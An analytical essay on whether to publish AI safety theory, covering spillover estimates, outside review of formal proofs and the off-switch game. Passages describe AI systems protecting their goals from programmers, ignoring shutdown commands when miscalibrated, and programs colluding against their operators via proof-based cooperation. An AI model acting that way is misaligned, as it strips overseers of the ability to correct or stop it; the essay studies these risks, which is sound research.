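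Keeping an AI's goals stable could reduce or increase the danger, depending on what happens when goals drift. Suppose, for illustration, that a builder has a 30% chance of specifying good goals, and that goals survive self-modification 40% of the time without the theory and 90% of the time with it. The theory then raises the chance of ending up with good goals from 12% to 27%, but it also raises the chance of keeping the original bad goals from 28% to 63%. If an AI whose goals drift is just as harmful as one with stable bad goals, the theory reduces the danger. But some drifting AIs might break down before they hurt anyone. If more than 30% of them did, and stable bad goals always led to disaster, the theory would make disaster more likely.

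A careless builder is less likely to choose good goals, which makes the theory less useful and harmless breakdowns more valuable. With a 6% chance of good goals instead of 30%, the theory would do harm if more than 6% of drifting AIs broke down harmlessly. This is a reason for caution, but it applies only to a builder who chooses goals carelessly and still takes the trouble to preserve them with difficult mathematics. The concern applies better to a hostile builder, who may know exactly what he wants the AI to do.

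Stable goals could also make mistakes harder to correct. A murderer whose preferences were as stable as Gandhi's in the earlier example would refuse a pill that made him gentle. An AI that could reliably protect its goals from accidental changes might also protect them from its programmers. Soares listed both the Löbian obstacle and corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that accepts correction, among the problems that MIRI had helped to state. A builder who used a solution to the Löbian obstacle without a solution to corrigibility could end up with an AI that nobody could fix.

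However, a capable AI with bad goals would have its own reasons to solve the problem, even if nobody had published a solution. The effect of publishing then depends on whether the AI could find a solution in time on its own. Some people in these discussions worried about a "competence gap" (a phrase they attributed to Bostrom), a period in which an AI can improve itself but can't yet ensure that its successors will share its goals. They saw the gap as a reason to solve the problem for the AI in advance. The same solution would also help an AI with bad goals keep those goals through the gap.

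Some of the theory's unsolved problems might even help people stop a dangerous AI. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* describes what can happen when an agent finds a proof that it will take some action, such as pressing a button. If the agent always does what such proofs say it will do, and its formal system can prove this, then the system proves "if there is a proof that the agent will press the button, the agent will press the button". By Löb's theorem, the system then proves that the agent will press the button, even if pressing it is a terrible idea. An agent willing to defy such proofs has different problems.

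An adversary might use weaknesses like these against an AI, and a published repair could remove them. But these weaknesses affect agents that act on formal proofs about themselves. A neural network trained on text and human feedback doesn't normally choose its actions that way, so withholding the repair would do little to make such a network easier to stop.

### New research from old theorems

The theories might also suggest new ideas. This was the worry behind Soares's comparison with probability theory, and it is the hardest to test because a new idea may not resemble its source.

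Löb's theorem, which looks like a pure limitation, has already had one surprising use. In 2014 Barasz, Christiano and colleagues used this area of logic to show how two computer programs could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Each program can read the other's code, and cooperates if it can prove that the other will. They don't get stuck waiting for each other, because if there is a proof that both will cooperate, each program can find it and so will cooperate. The formal system can verify this fact, so by Löb's theorem it proves that both will cooperate, and they do.

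A theory of reflective decision-making could one day help AI systems make trustworthy agreements, including agreements against the interests of the people who run them. The simple version requires programs whose code is short and clear enough to prove things about. Nobody can yet write such proofs about the behaviour of a large neural network, and two companies' models would not normally have access to each other's parameters.

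Other follow-up work has mostly stayed within theory. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) uses ideas from logical induction to design prediction markets for claims that no observation could settle. The papers on evolution and causal graphs developed functional decision theory for use in those subjects, and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* returned to the self-trust obstacle eleven years after the tiling paper. These papers show that published theory attracts new researchers, as Dai predicted. None of them offers a way to train a more capable AI. But there are only a handful of them, and a company that found a profitable use for one of these ideas might have kept it secret.

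One participant in the 2012 discussion also raised a much stranger possibility, that decision theory could make an unsafe AI sophisticated enough to control simpler AIs in other universes. The idea seems to be that an AI could influence minds it never meets if they predict its choices, much as the agent's reasoning determines what her twin will do. Nobody could check this claim, and a publication policy that gave it much weight could justify hiding almost anything.

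### From "not needed so far" to "no use later"

Nothing in the past decade suggests that the lack of a theory of reflection has held back unsafe projects, but the theory could still become useful to them. People can still watch how today's systems change, and a company can test each new model for weeks before relying on it. If an AI rewrote itself far more often, there might not be time to test each version this way, and its builders might then have more use for the theory.

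One defender of the theory imagined a person running as software who edits their own mind a billion times. That person would either make a disastrous mistake or become so cautious that they gave up most of the edits. Tiny risks add up, as they do over the million changes that Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined. To have a 90% chance of getting through all the edits safely, the person would have to keep the risk from each one to about 1 in 10 billion, and no realistic amount of testing could confirm a risk that low. The defender knew of no way except formally verified proofs to be confident enough in most of the edits.

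An AI may never need to change itself so deeply. In a recent discussion of tiling research, another commenter was more interested in designs with a "fixed meta level", in which the basic learning method stays the same while the AI it produces becomes very powerful. Large neural networks already resemble this. Training changes their parameters repeatedly, but the update rule is ordinary software written by engineers. An unsafe project could continue this way for years without meeting Löb's obstacle.

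If the obstacle does become important, AI systems may by then be doing much of the mathematics. Keeping a theorem secret would then protect people only until some project's AI rediscovered it. The delay could still be worthwhile if it covered the competence gap, the period when an AI is already rewriting itself but cannot yet prove the theorem. If AI systems become good at mathematics before they begin to rewrite themselves so deeply, there might be no such gap, and secrecy would achieve very little.

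The danger also depends on the kind of result. The self-trust obstacle explains why one kind of agent would fail, which gives an unsafe project little to build. Logical induction is an algorithm, but it is too slow to use. Researchers would have much more reason to hesitate before publishing a version that ran quickly on ordinary hardware, or a method that let existing coding agents make long chains of changes to themselves without drifting. Before publishing a method, they could test whether it improved a working system. If it did not, it might still be useful decades later, but it would be much less likely to give an unsafe project a sudden advantage.

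## Do more reviewers make a formal guarantee more reliable?

A group that keeps its safety theory private gives up outside review. How much it loses depends on how often outsiders would find errors that insiders miss. Mathematicians, cryptographers and programmers have tried both internal and outside review, so there is some evidence about how they compare.

### Who can find which mistake

A formal guarantee can fail in its model, its specification, its proof or its implementation. Different people are likely to notice each kind of failure, as the car example shows:

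| Part | Possible mistake | Who might notice | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Real cars cannot change speed instantly | An automotive engineer | The assumptions, in plain language |
| Specification | It ignores the vehicle behind | A driver or accident investigator | The specification, in plain language |
| Proof | One step uses a theorem where its conditions do not hold | A mathematician or a proof-checking program | The full proof |
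| Implementation | The controller responds after 0.7 seconds instead of 0.5 | A programmer or test engineer | The code and the car |

A developer who publishes safety theory lets outsiders examine everything except the implementation. Many readers are most useful for checking the model and the specification, because nobody can list in advance everyone who might know of something missing. A cyclist might see at once that a specification leaves out cyclists. Far fewer people can follow a difficult proof, and a developer could invite many of them to check it in private.

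The model and specification for an AI that works across the whole economy would involve almost every kind of expertise. A closed group could recruit reviewers from many fields, but it would have to guess which fields it needed.

### How many reviewers are enough

Suppose a guarantee contains a flaw and each reviewer has a 20% chance of finding it. If they work independently, the chance that all n reviewers miss it is 0.8^n. Three reviewers would find the flaw 49% of the time, and twenty would find it 99% of the time.

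Reviewers are rarely independent, because people who learned a subject from the same books tend to make the same assumptions. Suppose 30% of flaws are invisible to everyone in the group, and each reviewer has a 20% chance of finding any other flaw. Twenty reviewers would then find about 69% of flaws on average, and adding more people like them could never raise this above 70%.

A few skilled reviewers can be as effective as many weaker ones. If five experts each have a 50% chance of finding a visible flaw, at least one of them would find it 97% of the time. Sixteen of the weaker reviewers would be needed to do as well, and a published paper on reflective decision-making may not get sixteen careful readers.

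The experts can have blind spots too. If 30% of flaws are invisible to all five, their success rate falls to 68%. Adding five more experts of the same kind would raise it only to 70%. Adding one person from another field instead, with a 50% chance of noticing the flaws the experts can't see, would raise it to 83%. Closed review can therefore compete with publication when the reviewers are strong and differ in outlook.

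The public has a larger advantage when a guarantee contains several flaws, because a single missed flaw may make the guarantee worthless. If there were five independent flaws, all visible, the five experts would find all of them 85% of the time, while twenty weaker reviewers would find them all 94% of the time.

### Shared blind spots about safety

Bostrom suspected that secrecy would harm safety more than capability, even though it keeps outsiders from improving either. He thought people could deceive themselves more easily about an AI's safety than about its capability, because they get more objective feedback about capability. A company that overrates its AI's programming skill will find out when the programs don't work, but a company that overrates its AI's safety may see nothing wrong until a serious accident.

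This kind of optimism can lead everyone on a project to miss the same flaws, so adding employees would not help much. The problem may be worse for theories of reflective decision-making, because no working system uses them and so no test will expose their mistakes.

Critics of secret military research worry that when people inside a secret project disagree about a technical point, they can't easily ask outside experts, so the more powerful side may win even if it is wrong. But secret groups have also had successes. The United States National Security Agency probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers, years before it appeared in the open literature. Codebreakers get clear feedback, however, because an attack either works or doesn't, whereas a group trying to prove an AI safe has no equally quick test.

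Readers can also easily mistake a lack of criticism for a lack of problems. In an online discussion of an assessment that rated Paul Christiano's approach to alignment above MIRI's, Wei Dai worried that Christiano's approach looked more promising only because it had received less scrutiny. He thought people had discussed MIRI's approach online at least ten times as much. Various people, including some at MIRI, had apparently looked into Christiano's ideas without writing down their criticisms.

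Dai feared that each of these readers had thought of a different objection and decided it was not so bad, without knowing about the others. Suppose five readers each find a different problem, and each concludes that the approach still has an 80% chance of working. If the problems are independent and any one could be fatal, the chance is 0.8^5, or about 33%. Reviewers therefore need to share their objections as well as look for them. Publication makes sharing easier, though a closed group can do it by circulating written reports.

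The same discussion included an example of an expert panel whose members may have been too alike. Dai noticed that all four technical advisers Open Philanthropy had consulted about a grant to MIRI either had a background in machine learning or favoured an alignment approach based on it. He found no sign that the funder had consulted similarly sceptical advisers about its grant to OpenAI, where two of the four worked. Someone replied that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, one of the four, who had started out pursuing MIRI's approach. In reply, Dai named eight other people who knew the work well. The panel was probably strong enough to find many flaws in MIRI's research, but the funder could have chosen a more varied one without publishing anything.

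### Proof as a social process

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argues that a proof by itself does little to make people confident in a theorem, and that review matters more. Mathematicians explain a new proof to colleagues, circulate drafts and send the paper to referees. If readers find it convincing, they restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other work. They become more confident at each stage and find many of the errors.

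This process can be slow. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, and Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it eleven years later. Insiders sometimes catch errors before publication. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood presented their first joint result to the London Mathematical Society in June 1911, then discovered that their proof was wrong and never published it.

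De Millo and colleagues also warned that putting more mathematicians on a problem does not guarantee a believable proof. They described an American group and a Japanese group that announced contradictory results about the same topological object. The groups exchanged proofs, and each had a strong motive to find an error in the other's work, but neither could. A third group then produced a proof that supported the American result.

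The reviewers in this case had skill, motivation and full access to the proofs. A new attempt to derive the result finally helped. Publication makes such attempts more likely, since anyone interested can try. A closed group could assign the same problem to two separate teams, but it would need enough good researchers for both.

A published proof may go unread. De Millo and colleagues cited an estimate by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam that his profession published 200,000 theorems a year, most of which people ignored. An obscure safety theorem that has been public for years could have received less scrutiny than a secret one that five experts have checked.

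They drew a much stronger conclusion about software. They thought program verification was "bound to fail" because proofs that programs are correct tend to be long and tedious, so nobody would discuss or reuse them. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport disagreed in a published *Letter to the Editor*. He later wrote that their paper made excellent observations but reached some wrong conclusions, partly because it compared sensible engineering with a naive version of verification.

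### What a proof checker verifies

A computer can check a proof that is too tedious for people to read. In a proof checker such as Lean, the user writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in a formal language. The program checks that every step follows from the definitions, the accepted axioms and earlier theorems. A small central part of Lean, called the kernel, does the final check. The reader has to trust the kernel, but not the person or AI that wrote the proof.

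*Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) explains the close connection between checking proofs and checking programs. A program's type describes the kind of data it accepts and returns. Most types are simple, such as "takes a number and returns a number", but a type can also express a detailed mathematical claim. A program of that type then counts as a proof of the claim, and a computer can routinely check the proof by checking that the program has that type.

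In 1979, De Millo and colleagues supported one of their objections to formal verification with an estimate that a fully formal proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures would take about 2,000 pages. Asperti and colleagues replied that a checker can use earlier theorems without expanding everything into basic axioms. They also compared formal proofs to the machine code a compiler produces, which programmers rarely read because they trust the compiler. By 2009, researchers had verified complex compilers and parts of operating systems, which undermined the prediction that verification would fail.

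Proof checkers are especially useful when expert reviewers cannot fully check a proof. Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, using a large amount of computation. After three years, the reviewers for the *Annals of Mathematics* believed the proof but could not check it thoroughly. The journal published a short version and put the code and data online without reviewing them. Hales then started a project to check the whole proof by machine, which his team completed in 2014.

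But a proof checker can't determine whether the theorem guarantees what its users need. Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list, but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order and forgets to require that it contain the same items as the input. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, and Lean would accept a proof that it does.

If a specification is wrong, a checked proof that a program meets it gives no protection, however many people run the checker. Asperti and colleagues credited the computer scientist W. D. Maurer with distinguishing, in 1979, between showing formally that a program meets its specification and judging informally whether the specification meets users' expectations. Both are needed. Proof checkers help with the first task, so fewer experts need to read the proof and reviewers have more time for the model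 and specification, where a wide range of readers is most useful.

### Fourteen years with a flawed security proof

OCB2 is a method for encrypting long messages and detecting any attempt to alter them. It had a published proof of security, first appeared at a leading cryptography conference in 2004 and became part of an international standard in 2009. In October 2018, *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu) described attacks that let someone forge messages, and confirmed them on OCB2's reference code.

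The mistake was in the proof. OCB2 uses a component that is secure only under certain conditions, and OCB2 did not always meet them. Inoue and Minematsu had been re-examining the proof for educational purposes and looking for improvements. When they found what looked like a tiny gap, they tried to fix it, because they strongly believed that OCB2 was secure. After several failed attempts, they realised that the gap made an attack possible.

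At first they thought their attacks did not threaten the privacy of messages. Two weeks after their report became public, another cryptographer described a weakness in OCB2's privacy. Three days later, a third report showed how an attacker who could interfere with the communication might recover whole messages. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) combined the three reports, and the standards body began to withdraw the method. Within days of the first report, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying".

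This case supports publication, because the people who found the flaw and worked out its consequences belonged to different groups. It also shows how long public review can take. If readers had a 5% chance of finding the flaw each year, it would have had about a 49% chance of surviving fourteen years. Experts who reviewed the scheme before the conference and the standard had also missed it. A complete proof in a system like Lean would probably have exposed the flaw earlier, because the proof would have had to show that OCB2 met the component's conditions every time it used the component.

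In an early online argument about AI secrecy, one person objected that keeping the work hidden was "security through obscurity", which cryptographers generally distrust. A defender replied that the phrase applies when someone relies on a secret invention instead of a method that has survived public testing, and that no publicly tested method existed for safe AI. The defender was right about the choices available then, but if everyone keeps their methods secret, there may never be a publicly tested one.

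Another commenter worried that AI alignment would develop as public-key encryption had. By this account, attackers broke all the earliest schemes put into use, and later designers learned from the failures. The commenter expected alignment theory to take even longer, because its concepts are harder to define and its experiments harder to run. If builders use the first version of a safety theory in a very powerful AI, they may have no chance to learn from its failure. This is a good reason to publish a theory long before anyone relies on it.

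### Bugs around verified software

Even a correct, machine-checked proof can leave serious errors in the system around it. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several computers, and each came with machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code, comparing the systems with one another and testing them with network and disk faults.

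None of the bugs was in the protocols, the rules that keep the copies consistent, although Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol bugs and spent more than eight months on the work. They found that mature systems without such proofs had many protocol bugs, so verification seems to have worked well on the parts it covered.

Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi, for example, assumed that each client's request would arrive in one piece, and it could crash when only part of a request arrived. Chapar assumed a reliable network, so when the network delivered an old update twice, the old value could overwrite a newer one. Nine of the eleven made servers crash or stop responding.

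Two more bugs were in specifications. IronFleet contained a safeguard that stopped it from carrying out the same request twice, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the safeguard by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers said they already knew about the omission and understood the relevant standard of correctness differently. Outside reviewers were useful because they expected something the developers had not promised. The other bug was in Chapar, where a test of a photo-sharing program checked a condition that was already true, so the test could never fail.

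The other three bugs were in the verification tools. One tool missed the theorem prover's crash message and then reported that every program had passed, including programs that asserted something false. The core of the verifier, which reasons about proofs, was not at fault.

An outsider with only the published specifications and proofs could have found at most 2 of the 16 bugs, or 5 if they also had the verification tools. Finding the other 11 required the code that connected the verified part to the real world. A developer who publishes a safety theorem but keeps the implementation private would therefore still need someone to inspect the system, such as an embedded evaluator. The proportions might be very different for an AI system, since the study covered only three prototypes.

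Automated tests can also do some of the reviewers' work. Fonseca and colleagues built tools that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. One tool made random changes that disabled parts of IronFleet and checked whether the altered program still passed verification. It needed an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on the function tested, to disable the safeguard against repeated requests and still pass verification. A closed group could use this method to look for gaps in its own specifications. But Fonseca and colleagues designed the tools after studying these bugs, so the tools might do worse on unfamiliar ones.

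### Checking AI safety theory

Outsiders have also found weaknesses in published AI safety theory. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always chooses correctly, they will stop the harmful action, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the robot prefers to wait.

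If U is the action's value to the person, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). This is never less than the value of acting at once or switching off, so an uncertain robot has a reason to let people stop it.

Ryan Carey, who had not worked on that paper, gave examples in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) in which programmers' mistakes gave the robot wrong assumptions about what people value and removed its incentive to obey a shutdown command. For instance, if a mistake made the robot certain that its action was worth 10, it would expect no benefit from waiting, and even a slight penalty for delay would lead it to ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already stressed that the robot must be uncertain, so Carey did not find an invalid step in their proof. But the examples showed how easily an assumption could fail in practice, and Carey argued for safety methods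 that depend on fewer parts of the system being correct.

Carey needed only the published theory to make this criticism, but nobody outside MIRI could do the same for a result that Nate Soares announced in 2018. He wrote that he had "stumbled across a solution" to the original version of the tiling problem (how an agent can trust its successors). He said a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually", but that he was not spending much time on papers. No such paper seems to have appeared by October 2026.

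The solution may well be right. If four colleagues each had an independent 50% chance of finding a flaw, at least one would find it about 94% of the time. But the known ways around Löb's theorem all restrict the agent or the kind of trust it can have, and outsiders can't tell which restrictions Soares accepted or whether the solution would apply to a realistic AI. They can check these things for Sam Eisenstat's result on a version of the same problem, which was published that year.

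### Review in guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that an AI could help write a proof that a system meets its specification. A simpler program could check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote it. Human reviewers could then concentrate on the world model and the specification.

The world model would be very hard to review. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that researchers are unlikely to get strong guarantees about how AI behaves in the physical world, because they can't model the important threats or measure the starting conditions accurately enough. For example, a model that covers everything an AI might do to a person's health would have to include a great deal of biology that nobody yet understands.

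Dalrymple and colleagues would accept an upper limit on risk, which is a more realistic goal but still depends on the world model. Suppose a certificate shows that the risk of harm is at most one in a million if the model is right, but reviewers think there is a 2% chance that the model omits something important. The certificate then supports an overall limit of only about 2%. Reducing the reviewers' doubt to 1% would halve this limit, while making the proved figure a thousand times smaller would hardly change it. Outside reviewers who know about parts of the world that the model omits may therefore be more useful than additional experts on the proof.

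ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, with a budget of £59 million, set out to build some of the tools for this work, including a common language and platform for writing and maintaining world models and specifications and for checking proof certificates. A shared platform could help specialists from different fields review the same model. By August 2026 nobody had published a certificate of this kind for a frontier AI system. The approach is still more convincing for narrow systems, such as a controller for one kind of machine, than for a general-purpose AI.

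### Whether reviewers can keep up with AI

If AI systems begin to write large amounts of safety theory, there may not be enough people to check it. An early test came in mathematics in October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the release. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI acknowledged that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* that the collection included work on the Riemann zeta function and the Hodge conjecture, two of the most difficult subjects in mathematics.

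If each of the 722 manuscripts needed two referees for a week each, reviewing them all would take 1,444 weeks of work, or about 28 years for one person. This is a small burden for the whole profession, which publishes far more than 722 theorems a year. But only a few specialists can judge the hardest results, and they can't set aside all their other work.

Lean could make the task much easier. If every manuscript had a complete Lean proof, reviewers could let the computer check the reasoning and spend their time on the definitions and theorem statements. Reviewing those would take one person about 36 working weeks, at two hours per manuscript. Reviewers would still have to make sure that the formal theorem matched the manuscript's claim, since a small change in a definition can turn a famous problem into an easy one.

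It is too early to say how many of the manuscripts contain errors. The most useful evidence will be how often and how quickly mathematicians find mistakes in the results with and without Lean proofs. If serious errors in the formal results are rare and come mostly from definitions, a small closed group with good tools could check a lot of theory. But if specialists in other fields keep finding definitions that do not mean what they seem to, the case for publishing will be stronger.

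## How do the gains from publication compare with the harm?

Few people in the dispute have tried to put numbers on both the benefits of publishing safety research and the help it may give unsafe projects. Paul Christiano tried in 2023, in a comment on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a post by people at Conjecture who wanted safety researchers to stop advancing capabilities.

### Christiano's estimate

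Christiano used three quantities:

- A is the share of all AI researchers who work on existential safety, which means preventing catastrophes that could destroy humanity or its future. He suggested 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly we define the work.
- B is spillover. It compares how much these researchers speed up capabilities by accident with how much they would speed them up by working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
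- C compares the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month with the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month. He guessed that the harm is about 10 times as large.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 AI researchers work on safety. In a month, those 100 produce one month of safety progress. If they switched to capabilities, they would add about a tenth of a month of capability progress. With a spillover of 10%, their safety work accidentally adds about a hundredth of a month of capability progress. If a month of capability progress does 10 times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good, the accidental harm cancels about a tenth of the benefit.

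In general, the harm divided by the benefit is A × B × C. If a tenth of AI researchers work on safety, this is 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.1, or 10%. It falls to 1% if a hundredth of them do.

The harm exceeds the benefit when A × B × C is greater than 1. If B is 10%, C must exceed 100 when A is 10%, or 1,000 when A is 1%. Christiano's guess for C would have to be too low by a factor of more than 10 in the first case and more than 100 in the second.

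Christiano's figure for C depends on what else is making the world safer. If powerful AI arrives a month sooner, people lose a month of safety research, lawmaking, security improvements and anything else that would have helped them prepare. If safety research is a tenth of all this useful activity, losing a month of everything does 10 times as much harm as losing a month of safety research alone. He expected C to rise as the world responded more to AI, so by his reasoning it is probably higher in 2026 than it was in 2023. But C would reach 100 only if safety research were only 1% of the useful activity.

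*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives another reason to think C is high. Researchers can use AI systems to help with safety work, but if development goes twice as fast, they have half as long to use each generation before the next replaces it.

Gan (2026), however, in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models one risk that builds up every month while people use AI at a given level of capability, and another that comes with each increase in capability. Slower progress prolongs the first risk and leaves the second unchanged, although it also gives safety researchers more time to reduce both. Longer exposure therefore cancels some of the benefit of a delay.

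Christiano thought his first calculation probably overstated the harm. Faster chips, experience with products and a growing supply of trained people also bring powerful AI closer, and he attributed less than 30% of the acceleration to capabilities research. This would reduce the range from 1–10% to at most 0.3–3%. His own estimate was about 1%.

He expected most of the disagreement to be about B. In his experience, other people concerned about safety seemed to put it at about 100%, and often at 1,000% for good alignment work. If A is 10% and C is 10, the harm equals the benefit when B is 100% and is 10 times the benefit when B is 1,000%.

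A whole field is unlikely to have a B of 1,000%, because its members would have to be 10 times better at advancing capabilities by accident than on purpose. But a single lucky discovery could be that valuable.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of B in 2025 or 2026. Gan found that committing early to a fixed division of computing power causes little loss unless safety work also advances capability, but the amount of spillover is an assumption of the model. Gan also noted that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research, which may help explain why there is no good measurement. In *Expert Survey* (2025), one respondent worried that research on forecasting AI capabilities might enable enough dual-use advances to offset its safety benefits. So the concern persists, but this response doesn't indicate how large the effect is.

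### When one paper does most of the harm

An average can hide a few very harmful papers. Suppose a field produces 100 papers of equal value to safety. Ninety-nine have a spillover of 5% and one has a spillover of 500%. The average is just under 10%, as Christiano assumed, but that one paper causes about half the harm. If A is 10% and C is 10, the paper does five times as much harm as good. Withholding it would roughly halve the total harm and lose only 1% of the benefit.

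Reviewers who tried to find the dangerous paper would also withhold some harmless ones by mistake. If each paper's value to safety counts as 1, withholding the dangerous paper gains 4, because it avoids a harm of 5 but loses a benefit of 1. Withholding a harmless paper loses 0.95. The reviewers could therefore withhold four harmless papers and still do slightly more good than harm, but a fifth mistake would make the review worse than publishing everything.

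The answer changes if only 1% of AI researchers work on safety. The dangerous paper would then do half as much harm as good, so the field should publish all 100 papers. This is because one paper makes up a larger share of progress in a smaller safety field, so losing it matters more.

*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* (2023) adapts Christiano's estimate to individual papers. It suggests comparing how many people would use a paper for safety with how many would use it for capabilities, then how much progress each group would make. A paper on the theory of agents would probably have a larger share of readers who use it for safety than one on turning a language model into an agent.

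The author admitted that hard numbers for this calculation are practically impossible to find, and later endorsed the post less strongly. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of how neural networks reach their outputs), had objected that newcomers greatly overestimate the harm of publishing and may become too anxious to stay in the field. This is a real drawback of asking every author to do such a calculation, especially since most first papers have little effect.

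### Whether careless builders use safety results

Christiano counted a month of safety progress as a benefit without separately considering who would apply it. If builders apply only a fraction of that progress, the benefit shrinks by the same fraction. On his figures, publication would still do more good than harm unless they applied less than 10% of it, or less than 1% with the lower value of A. But he was thinking of the field as a whole, and careless builders may apply far less than everyone else.

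There is little good evidence of how much careless builders use published safety theory. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that safety and reliability papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had far more citations in total than those from leading academic institutions. Work from the large companies evidently reaches many readers, but a citation doesn't show that anyone changed an AI system because of it. The result is discouraging for a small institute that hopes careless builders will notice its theorems.

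Builders have clearer reasons to adopt a safety method when it also makes a product more useful or helps them obey the law. Amodei pointed out in a 2025 essay on interpretability that the law requires some decisions to be explainable, so a company may need to understand its AI's reasoning even if it has no interest in preventing a catastrophe. A proof about self-modifying agents offers no similar advantage yet.

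The safety results that careless builders are most likely to adopt may also have the most spillover. A method that makes an AI more helpful to customers spreads quickly because it makes money, while a method that only makes the AI safer may need a law or an industry standard to spread. Publishing a method that only improves safety is less dangerous, but it also achieves less until builders have a reason to use it.

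### Would someone else find it anyway?

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes suggested asking whether capabilities researchers would discover and publish an idea themselves before AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world. If they would, he thought an alignment researcher might as well keep quiet and work on something else until they did, even if the idea had some value for safety. The researcher would also waste less time if the idea was wrong.

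Other people use the same prediction to justify publishing, since an idea that everyone will soon have can't do much extra harm. Both arguments are reasonable because rediscovery reduces the benefits of publication as well as the harm. If someone else would publish the same result in a year, publishing now brings the benefits and the harm forward by a year. The balance between them changes only if the other researchers would find one use of the result and miss the other. For example, a company might discover a safety paper's training trick on its own but never think of the paper's safety method. Publication would then give the company a temporary advantage and everyone else a lasting safety benefit.

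Byrnes's test gives little reason to withhold most theory about reflective decision-making. Companies seem to make progress without solving Löb's obstacle, so a researcher who waited for them to publish a solution could wait a very long time. The wait may be shorter if models like the one behind OpenAI's 722 manuscripts start working on these problems.

The Conjecture post argues that people are too quick to assume that others would find an idea anyway. Few researchers work at the cutting edge of machine learning, and they can miss ideas that seem obvious to someone else. The post's example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to the post, a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it spread, and this delay slowed progress considerably. One commenter doubted the story and thought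 the technique became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it. If so, publishing the idea earlier would have made little difference.

The authors also argued that a small advance now can have large effects later, because progress compounds. A critic replied that this is wrong if capability grows exponentially. Suppose capability doubles every year and a discovery suddenly raises it by 1%. Every later milestone then arrives log₂(1.01) years, or about five days, sooner. The gap in capability grows over time, but the head start stays at five days, however early the discovery comes. The advance that the post called small equaled a third or a half of the time left before catastrophe in its graph.

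The post's authors answered that the graph was only an illustration. They also worried that an impressive advance would attract investment, which could speed up progress much more than the advance itself. This is a better argument, but it applies mainly to results that impress investors, and few theorems do.

Some of the lost time may also be regained later. Christiano thought that if researchers avoided an easy improvement, progress would be slower until someone noticed it, and then faster. One commenter gave an example in which making AI look a year more advanced today brings powerful AI only half a year closer. People lose a year now but regain half a year later, when safety researchers have more dangerous systems to study. If time is twice as valuable then, the effects cancel. But someone from the research group AI Impacts reported that large advances in AI and other technologies did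 not seem to slow the progress that followed, though the group had not published this work and considered it very preliminary.

### Waiting when release can't be undone

Christiano's formula gives no extra weight to the fact that nobody can withdraw a published idea. This matters if the authors might learn more about the danger by waiting.

Suppose a paper has a 90% chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 10% chance of doing 5 units of harm. Publishing it now has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the authors wait a year, they will learn whether the paper is harmful, but a fifth of the benefit will be gone. Waiting and then publishing only if the paper is safe has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Waiting is therefore better, even though publishing now would probably turn out well.

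If the authors learned nothing during the year, they would face the same choice with less at stake. If the possible harm had also shrunk by a fifth, publication would be worth 0.32, so they would have done better to publish at once. Permanent secrecy would be worth nothing. A delay is therefore easiest to justify when someone is actively investigating the danger and expects to finish soon. This is more realistic for a training method, which a company can test in weeks, than for a theorem that might lead to something in 30 years.

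Publishing a single paper is irreversible, but one respondent observed that posting almost any comment on the internet is too. Irreversibility is a strong reason for caution only when the possible harm is large.

### Human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known case of safety research that became a product method. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano wrote that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He wanted to show that it could work, so that people could move on to harder problems, such as how to judge an AI's work without fully understanding it.

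Christiano began working full-time at OpenAI in 2017, and the first project succeeded. A language-model prototype that year did not look promising, but a larger team under Geoffrey Irving completed a language-model version in 2019. Christiano later led the team as it refined the method until it seemed ready for products, and others at OpenAI then applied it there.

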